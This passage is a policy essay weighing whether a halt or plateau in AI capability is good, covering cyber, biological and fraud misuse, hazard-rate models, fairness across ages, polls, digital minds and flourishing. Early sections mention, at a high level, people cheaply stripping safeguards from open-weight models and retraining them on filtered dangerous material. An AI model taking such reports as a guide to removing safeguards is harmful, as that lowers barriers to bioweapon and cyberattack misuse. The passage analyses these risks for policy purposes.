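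Access would probably widen on a plateau because AI keeps getting cheaper. If the computing needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $400,000 in five years. A halt that also restricts research on algorithms would slow the fall in cost.

Open-weight models spread access further. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed models in late 2025, and on a plateau the open models would have time to catch up. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, and its developer cannot make them install a safer version.

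Users can also remove the safeguards. Nielsen (2025) reports in *ASI existential risk* that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to make an open model far more helpful with dangerous biology. People also learn to get more out of old models. Bengio and colleagues mention outsiders who, by adding software around existing models, got stronger hacking performance than the developers had measured before release.

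Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In one result that Bengio and colleagues cite, this filtering resisted later tampering ten times as well as safeguards added after training.

Filtering training data may work less well against cyberattacks than for narrower subjects, such as dangerous pathogens, because a model that is good at writing and repairing code has probably learned most of what it needs to find flaws in code. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough skill and computing power can try to train it on the missing material.

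### Cyberattacks and the PHP flaws

Criminals and state-backed groups already use AI to break into computers. Bengio and colleagues describe an intrusion, made public in November 2025, in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and people made only the main decisions. Underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to less skilled attackers. Reported ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87 percent in a year, but better detection may explain part of the rise, and AI's contribution is unclear. By the end of 2025, nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out entirely alone. In tests in 2026, agents broke into real systems, which suggests that AI is getting closer to doing so.

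In October 2026, AI helped uncover two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. The flaws let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they had existed for years, and that AI helped researchers turn them into working attacks and helped defenders test the repairs. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

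Defenders had only a short head start. Details leaked before the planned announcement, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out on 21 October. Website operators then spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to check whether it was installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Many took their sites offline as a precaution.

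Five days later, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. The same day, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a further flaw that would not get an emergency fix. Defenders seem to have avoided the worst, though nobody had established how many organisations were compromised.

A plateau would help with this kind of problem because an AI of fixed ability can find only so many flaws in a given piece of software. If today's AI could find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used programs, and defenders removed half of those remaining each year, about 31 would be left after five years. A stronger model would find flaws the old one missed, and the number would jump.

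New software slows this progress. If programmers added 100 flaws a year that the same AI could find, the total would level off at around 200. Defenders also have to get repairs installed, and many old devices never receive them. But over a decade or two, owners could replace much of that equipment and train their staff.

### Biological attacks

AI models already contain a great deal of biological knowledge that could be misused. In a study cited by Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a weapon.

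Studies of how much AI helps with weapons development have reached mixed results. Early ones found that it added little or nothing beyond what the internet already offered. A later one found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially with harmless tasks chosen to resemble steps in weapons development. An attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, and experts disagree about how much protection these barriers still provide. Laws and treaties limit what researchers can test, and governments keep much of the relevant information secret. The evidence also predates the models of late 2026, which may well give more help.

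A plateau would leave specialised biological tools in circulation, and these have fewer safeguards than chatbots. Only 3 percent of the 375 tools in one survey had any safeguards. Another study rated 23 percent of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and more than 60 percent of those were fully open source.

Most defences against biological attacks do not require better AI. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. Governments can watch for outbreaks, reduce the spread of disease indoors, stockpile medical supplies and pay for drugs that work against many viruses. These measures take years to put in place, so extra time is valuable, but only if governments and companies use it. Screening also has to cover nearly every supplier, because an attacker can look for one that doesn't screen.

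### Fraud

Fraud does not need especially capable AI. In studies that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80 percent of the time, and people mistook an AI's text for a human's 77 percent of the time after a five-minute conversation. Criminals have used fake voices and videos to pose as victims' relatives and to get executives to transfer millions. People also use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and most of the victims are women and girls.

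Nobody knows the total harm from this misuse, partly because victims are often too embarrassed to report it. Warning labels help only a little. In one experiment, they raised the share of AI-generated videos that people recognised from 10.7 to 21.6 percent.

AI-generated fakes already fool most people, so halting further progress would prevent relatively little fraud. Fraud could still increase as tools get cheaper and criminals more practised. But some defences work however good the fakes become. A bank that calls a customer back on a known number can catch a perfect imitation as easily as a poor one. Detection software would also stay useful for longer because it would not have to keep up with new generators.

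Fraud makes life on a plateau worse but is very unlikely to end civilisation, so it belongs among the ordinary harms counted in *V*. The worst cyberattacks and biological attacks are counted there too, but they also add to the yearly risk of catastrophe.

### Do defenders need better AI than attackers?

While AI keeps improving, developers can give defenders the newest models first. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers already restrict certain products to vetted organisations. If open-weight models follow within a year, early access gives defenders a head start of several months with each new generation. On a plateau, defenders eventually lose this advantage because attackers get AI as good as anyone's.

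Giving defenders AI as capable as the attackers' can seem inadequate, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to find them all. If a program has 20 serious flaws and a defender independently finds each with 95 percent probability, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one remains. Even at 99 percent, that chance is 18 percent.

But an attacker with the same model as the defender will tend to miss the same flaws. The defender can also search before releasing the program, and can often read source code that the attacker cannot see. Bengio and colleagues report that AI's success at analysing source code does not reliably carry over to systems whose code is hidden. In software, a defender with the time and money to use AI thoroughly may therefore need only a model as good as the attacker's.

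Defenders do have one disadvantage, which is that they need more reliable tools than attackers do. A hospital cannot install a security agent that sometimes shuts down the wrong machine, while a criminal loses little if an attack fails. No standard methods exist yet for checking the quality of AI security tools. A plateau would give organisations years to develop them for models that stay the same.

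Biological misuse is harder to judge because attack and defence are so different. A pathogen released once could spread before anyone notices it, while a vaccine needs testing, production and distribution. Stronger AI might speed up vaccine development, but it might also help someone design a pathogen. On a plateau, the balance between attack and defence depends mostly on how much countries spend on screening, monitoring and protection.

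A plateau therefore probably favours defenders in software over time, after a difficult period in which access to powerful tools spreads faster than vulnerabilities are fixed. In biology, the evidence isn't good enough to say whether attackers or defenders would gain.

### Power in anyone's hands

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give to whoever used it. He thinks the debate focuses too much on AI escaping control. Knowledge of how the world works can be used for good or bad purposes. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and electronics, and to nuclear weapons.

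Developers can train AI to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects armies, companies and open-source groups to disagree about what it should refuse. The techniques that make a model safe can also help others build a less restricted one. He fears that such a model might discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of such a technology, and it may not exist.

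Nielsen's main example of people who might use one is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the end of the world in the 1990s. It had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained in science. By one historian's account, police found that it had enough nerve agent to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens and affected thousands. The group had the intention and some of the materials, but lacked the competence to succeed. AI could give a similar group more of that competence.

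Nielsen assumes that superintelligence exists and says he is not discussing today's systems. His argument is therefore mainly a reason to prefer a plateau, and it applies even if researchers solve alignment. If, for example, a launch has a 5 percent chance of ending in a misalignment catastrophe and, if it does not, an 8 percent chance of ending in catastrophic misuse, the total risk is about 12.6 percent.

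Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies usually allow new technology and deal with problems as they appear. He agrees that this works well in the short term, but doubts that institutions can react quickly enough if superintelligence produces one new danger after another. The approach is more likely to work on a plateau, where new dangers should arrive more slowly.

Even during a long plateau, scientists using existing AI might find a recipe for ruin, though they can sometimes hold back from dangerous work. Nielsen describes researchers who publicly gave up work towards mirror bacteria after concluding that these hypothetical organisms, which immune systems might fail to recognise, could cause mass extinction.

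### How the yearly risk adds up

At 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative risk of catastrophe reaches 9.5 percent in a century and passes a one-off risk of 10 percent after about 105 years. At 1 percent a year, it passes 10 percent in less than 11 years and reaches 63 percent in a century. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the true one. The risk would add to the operating hazard in Gan's model, which covers only misaligned AI.

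The total risk from misuse stays limited if the yearly risk keeps halving. Early work on defences is especially valuable during a plateau because it reduces the risk in every later year.

The comparison with a launch also depends on whether a successful launch would end the danger. The table adds a yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone to the ordinary death rate in Bostrom's go/no-go model. Without that added risk, people on the plateau would have a remaining life expectancy of 40 years.

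| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Years left after success, before the added risk | Cutoff if success ends the risk | Cutoff if the risk continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 36% | 32% |
| 1% | 60 | 52% | 24% |
| None | 1,400 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 1,400 | 97% | 93% |
| 1% | 1,400 | 98% | 69% |

Misuse on the plateau makes launching superintelligence more attractive if superintelligence would stop the misuse, for instance by detecting attacks and producing vaccines quickly. If the danger would continue after a launch, it makes launching less attractive, because people with much longer lives ahead of them have more to lose. If Nielsen is right that superintelligence would make dangerous technology easier to obtain, the yearly risk might rise after a successful launch, which would lower the cutoff further.

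### When faster progress makes the world safer

If the present is already dangerous, moving through it quickly may be safer than staying in it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, express this with a yearly hazard *δ* that depends on the level of technology *A*. The total is the hazard added up over time:

total hazard = ∫ *δ*(*A*) d*t* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / (speed of progress) d*A*

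Moving through a stage of technological development twice as fast roughly halves the total risk of catastrophe during that stage. If the risk is 0.5 percent a year, the total is about 18 percent for a stage that lasts 40 years and 9.5 percent for one that lasts 20. A society that stops partway through faces the same annual risk indefinitely, so its total risk approaches 100 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the hazard might fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable, so they will give up more income for safety. The hazard can then rise at first and fall later, a pattern known as a Kuznets curve. In their simulation, today's hazard is about 0.1 percent a year, which they chose to match an often-cited estimate. The hazard rises for about 25 years and then declines, and civilisation has a 65 percent chance of surviving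 in the long run.

In the same simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump depended on an AI launch with a one-off risk above roughly 1.1 percent, civilisation would be safer without the launch. At today's hazard, a faster escape therefore justifies little transition risk.

Speed has a different effect when the danger comes from developing new technology. Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power *ζ*. If *ζ* is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the time needed to reach a given level of technology, so the total risk stays the same. If *ζ* is 2, the yearly hazard quadruples and the total risk doubles. Faster progress lowers the total risk only if *ζ* is below 1. Stopping completely always minimizes this kind of risk, because society never tries the most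 dangerous experiments.

A good government can raise this threshold by spending more on safety when progress speeds up. With the simulation's values, the threshold rises from 1 to 5, but only after society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, about 25 years from now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that the model may overstate this effect because it assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for disease works this way, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

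Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive if any risky technology already exists. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, takes this to mean that slowing technological progress usually makes civilisation less safe. This overstates the result, which depends on several conditions.

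Long-term survival is possible only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough for its total over time to stay finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain, and faster progress cannot improve the odds. In the 2024 model, the hazard falls fast enough only if welfare curvature is above 1, which means that people value extra consumption much less as they get richer. Safety spending must also be able to reduce the hazard faster than new technology raises it.

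Governments must respond reasonably well too. In an online discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader objected that fear of conquest can lead countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. According to the *Summary* of his paper, David Thorstad objected that the draft tied risk to consumption, when new technology probably causes the worst dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model meets his objection because its hazard rises directly with technology. The model still assumes a planner who makes the best choice at every moment, and they admit that serious policy failures could reverse the result.

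The most important condition for an AI plateau is that all technologies speed up or slow down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, while separate safety measures reduce the hazard by a factor of (1 + *t*)^2. If *k* is 0.5, the total hazard is finite and civilisation may survive. If *k* rises to 1.5 and safety does not speed up, the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

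An AI plateau slows one technology, while vaccines, DNA screening and software repair can keep improving. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of such selective progress could be quite valuable if transformative AI is close. The economy would also keep growing, so people could still become richer and spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's warning about stagnation would apply to an AI plateau mainly if those defences could not improve enough without stronger AI.

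## Whether a plateau should count as a good outcome

People who call a plateau good may mean that it is better than today, better than the expected result of going ahead with transformative AI, or close to the best attainable future. The same plateau can meet some of these standards and fail others.

### Good compared with what?

If existing AI and ordinary research raised the average remaining life on a plateau from 40 years to 50, the plateau would be better than today by that measure, but not by much. In Bostrom's simple model, 50 remaining years correspond to a death rate of 2 percent a year. If misuse of existing AI added a 0.5 percent yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, the average would drop back to 40.

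Whether the plateau is also better than going ahead depends on the risk of a launch and the value of success. If a catastrophe has zero value, the plateau is better whenever the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 minus the plateau's share of the value of success. For example, a plateau that offers 83 percent of that value is better than a launch with more than a 17 percent risk of catastrophe.

| Measure of value | Plateau | Success | Plateau's share of success | Risk above which the plateau is better |
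|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years left, if success does not end ageing | 50 | 60 | 83% | 17% |
| Jones's welfare formula, curvature 2 | 379 | 458 | 83% | 17% |
| Years left, if success ends ageing | 50 | 1,400 | 4% | 96% |
| Possible future lives | 10^13 | 10^30 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

The last row compares a permanent plateau on Earth with the settlement of a supercluster. At a 25 percent risk, the plateau is better than a launch if success would not end ageing, and far worse if it would.

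The plateau falls far short of the best attainable future if that future includes an end to ageing or the settlement of space. If neither is possible, a plateau worth 83 percent of success looks much less like a loss.

A plateau can also be both the right choice and a sad result. Someone who is nearly certain that a launch would kill everyone should prefer the plateau but can still regret that nobody found a safe way to a 1,400-year life.

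### How scenario writers grade plateaus

"A bright winter", the good ending of CFG's plateau story, includes a crash in AI stocks, failed start-ups and a rise in cybercrime. It is good mainly because people have time to adapt. Open models keep AI cheap, doctors learn to check its diagnoses, and large companies and essential services strengthen their defences. In "Decentralised mayhem", few people act on warnings about an open model before ransomware hits shops, logistics networks and local governments. The attackers in that ending have somewhat better AI, but part of the difference between the two endings is how well people prepared.

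CFG judges its endings by safety, trust and access to AI, so its good ending counts as good compared with disorder. The story leaves out the patients whom stronger AI might have cured. It also includes AI companions that are more addictive than ever, a problem left unaddressed in the good ending. A reader who cares most about medicine or human relationships could reasonably rate the same events lower.

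The two slow-progress scenarios from the Government Office for Science hold capability equal and vary everything else.

| Score from 1 to 5 | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 5 |
| Security | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 |

The Government Office for Science does not add up these scores, but the totals show how much the ranking depends on priorities. If capability is left out and the displacement score is reversed so that fewer lost jobs count as better, "Slow Burn" gets 16 points and "Open Frontier" gets 15. Counting security double widens that lead to 20 to 17, while counting adoption double instead puts "Open Frontier" ahead by 18 to 17.

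Both scenarios also contain harms that the totals don't show. In "Slow Burn", many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance, and hostile states use AI agents to sway voters. In "Open Frontier", technology, finance and professional firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers, who generally find new work but often at much lower pay.

### Who gains and who loses

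Delay most harms people with little time left. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life. An 80-year-old with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67 percent, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left should accept only 25 percent. At a risk of 30 percent, a launch raises the older person's expected years from 10 to 21 and lowers the younger person's from 60 to 56. By this measure, a plateau that prevents the launch is better for the younger person but worse for the older one.

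Poor people also have more to gain from a launch, provided that they share in its benefits. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to wait on average, because their lower life expectancy outweighs the fact that their populations are younger.

Bostrom gives extra weight to the worst off, an approach called prioritarianism, which makes an earlier launch more attractive. The combined cutoff for the 80-year-old and the 20-year-old is 36 percent if they count equally and 43 percent if the older person's years count double.

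But an 80-year-old has already had 60 more years of life than a 20-year-old, so is not obviously worse off. Bostrom thinks past years should not weaken a person's claim to more life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30. There is only one dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the child has the stronger claim just because they have lived fewer years.

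Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare the total length of people's lives. On that measure, people around 80 may be the worst off in rich countries, because the young can expect decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already lived longer. Giving extra weight to the worst off would still favour an earlier launch in those countries. He is less sure about poor countries, where many infants die.

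Part of this argument reverses if a life is full at about 70, a view Bostrom calls the "full cup" and rejects. The 80-year-old then has almost nothing to gain from a launch. The 20-year-old can already expect to reach 80, so living to 100 would add almost nothing, while a failed launch would take away 50 years that count. If success made life longer but no better, hardly any risk would be acceptable to the 20-year-old. If it made life twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would be 50 percent.

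Bostrom replies that this view confuses old age with the illness, loneliness and decline that now come with it. If medicine restored youthful health, he sees no reason why life should lose its value at 70. The study of hospital patients aged 80 and over gives him some support. Survivors who were asked again a year later were even less willing to trade time for better health. People who answered on the patients' behalf underestimated how much the patients valued their remaining time.

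This is good evidence that old people want to live, but it does not settle what is fair. An 80-year-old can want many more years and still think a 20-year-old has a stronger claim not to be killed, because the 20-year-old has not yet had a normal lifespan. Philosophers call this the "fair innings" view. Bostrom distinguishes it from the full cup, and his reply to the full cup does not refute fair innings.

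### Consent to a shared risk

All these calculations add up people's interests without requiring their consent. The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison can refuse surgery, but a launch would expose everyone to the risk, whether or not they agreed to it.

A halt also imposes one group's choice on another. Someone with a year to live might gladly accept a 50 percent risk for a cure, but nobody can launch superintelligence for that person alone. Requiring everyone's consent would rule out both options, because some people would refuse a launch and others a halt.

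A society could instead require more agreement for the choice that is harder to undo. Governments can end a halt but cannot reverse extinction, so this rule favours halting until most people agree to go ahead. The case for halting is weaker if the halt is likely to become permanent, and deaths during the wait are also irreversible.

The Future of Life Institute has organised a statement along these lines. According to AI News' *Coalition calls for ban on superintelligent AI development amid safety fears*, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and there is significant public approval. Häggström similarly demands approval from a solid majority of the world's population. Measuring such approval worldwide would be difficult, and young children, who have the most years at stake, could not take part.

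### What Americans say they want

In autumn 2025, the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute. The firm described superhuman AI as far better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, and mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30 percent said nobody should ever develop it. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent wanted either no development at all or none until it was proven safe. Only 5 percent wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

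Only the 30 percent clearly want a permanent plateau. The other 34 percent want one until someone proves superhuman AI safe, though it would be permanent if nobody ever did.

Among respondents, 58 percent said that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI, while 66 percent said that possible human extinction was a good reason not to build it.

Opponents tended to be older and supporters younger, the reverse of what Bostrom's account of their interests suggests. Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences can differ from their interests. Older people may think AI is more dangerous, for instance, or care about their grandchildren. Still, justifying an early launch as a benefit to the old is awkward if they are more likely to oppose it.

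In September 2026, Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Because the question was about companies, some opponents might accept a public or international project. The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, so they do not show whether opposition rose or fell.

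Other polls suggest that most Americans want AI development to slow but not stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found this preference. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64 percent of adults think AI is developing too fast, 27 percent think the speed is about right and 8 percent think it is too slow.

A policy's support in a poll also depends on the alternatives offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between policies. Mandatory safety standards beat every alternative, and having no regulation always lost. A pollster can therefore make a ban look popular or unpopular, depending on whether the alternative is no regulation or mandatory safety standards.

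Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival. But respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others, which a plateau would not stop.

To measure support for a plateau, a poll would have to ask how many years of delayed cures people would accept for a given reduction in risk. It would also have to reach beyond the United States, which has only about 4 percent of the people who would share that risk.

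### Work, agency and a world people can understand

People value more than longer lives and higher incomes. In Keep The Future Human, Anthony Aguirre describes losses that could follow even if advanced AI did what its owners wanted. Most workers might have nothing of economic value to add. People might no longer understand the systems they depend on. He thinks human culture could effectively end once AI creates or selects most of the text, music and film that people consume.

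Aguirre also expects people to give up control voluntarily. A company director whose rivals let AI make their decisions would have to do the same, and would end up just approving whatever the AI proposed. Aguirre allows that a world of powerful AI outside human control might be a good place to live, but he objects that "it wouldn't be our world".

He would rather see people build powerful AI tools but stop short of systems that are highly capable, highly autonomous and very general all at once. This is close to a deliberate plateau with an exemption for narrow tools, such as successors to AlphaFold. But the most useful research assistant may be both general and autonomous, which gives companies a strong reason to make their tools more so.

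How much these values change the comparison depends on what else success would bring. In the example based on Jones's formula, if the loss of work and control made every year after success 10 percent less valuable, the cutoff would fall from 17 to 8 percent. A 20 percent reduction would make the plateau better than even a perfectly safe launch. But if success meant 1,400 years of life, the same 20 percent reduction would lower the cutoff by only about one percentage point.

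A plateau does not automatically protect these values. Aguirre notes that students and artists already feel forced to use AI because others do. In "Slow Burn", office workers spend more time on judgment and less on routine tasks, but there are fewer of the most junior jobs, so fewer people may get the chance to learn that judgment.

A plateau also preserves some things that are not worth keeping. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 65 percent of people called getting rid of dangerous jobs a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts. Illness and early death also take away people's control over their lives, often more completely than a machine would.

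### Digital minds

A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience. If AI developers created many such minds, the quality of their lives could matter a great deal. Bostrom leaves digital minds out of his paper on timing to keep the analysis manageable.

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The median estimates were a 20 percent chance that digital minds would exist by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Assuming that the first appeared by 2040, the experts expected digital minds to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people within another five years. The survey probably included too many people who already took the subject seriously, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge, so these figures may be too high.

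The experts disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives, though they leaned slightly towards yes. Developers might design them to be happy, or might neglect their welfare and make them suffer during training. Most thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AI reached human-level general ability. A plateau might therefore prevent a great deal of either happiness or suffering, and it is uncertain which.

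The experts also slightly favoured a moratorium on digital minds until 2040. They could do so and still expect digital minds to have good lives, because people could use the time to learn how to recognise such minds and treat them decently. This reasoning supports a temporary plateau more than a permanent one.

A plateau would offer no such protection if existing AI already had experiences. The experts' median estimate was only 4.5 percent that digital minds would exist by 2025. But if they do exist, wider use of the same models would multiply any suffering, and people might not notice. The experts expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds can feel.

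### Survival without flourishing

A plateau may help humanity survive, but MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that avoiding catastrophe is not enough. Humanity could survive and still achieve only a small fraction of what was possible. He uses a simple model:

value of the future = chance of surviving × flourishing

Flourishing here means how good the future is if humanity survives. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 percent and the average surviving future is worth 20 percent of the best one. The expected value is 16 percent of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 20 percent, while doubling flourishing would raise it to 32 percent.

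MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, gives survival and flourishing roughly equal priority. He thinks more is at stake in flourishing and that it is more neglected, but that progress on it is probably harder.

A permanent plateau does badly on this view even if nobody dies because of it. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, Forethought's summary of its essays, counts anything that soon locks in a future of almost no value as a failure to survive. A permanent plateau could fit that definition, much as it fits Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe.

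A successful launch can also fall short of the best future. MacAskill thinks the best futures are a narrow target that people would have to aim for, so avoiding catastrophe would not be enough to reach them. If the average success is worth 20 percent of the best future, a plateau worth 83 percent of the average success is worth about 17 percent of the best future.

In MacAskill's model, people who care about future generations also have a reason to favor a temporary plateau even if it doesn't make AI safer. Suppose waiting leaves the risk of the launch at 20 percent, adds a 2 percent chance of another catastrophe, and has a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent. If a permanent plateau is worth nothing, waiting would still be worthwhile if it raised flourishing from 20 percent of the best possible level to about 23 percent. People might achieve that by agreeing, for example, on how to share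 the gains from AI or treat digital minds.

They could also waste the time, or use it to build surveillance states that would shape whatever came next. If flourishing fell from 20 to 18 percent during the same wait, even a perfectly safe launch at the end would not make up for the loss.
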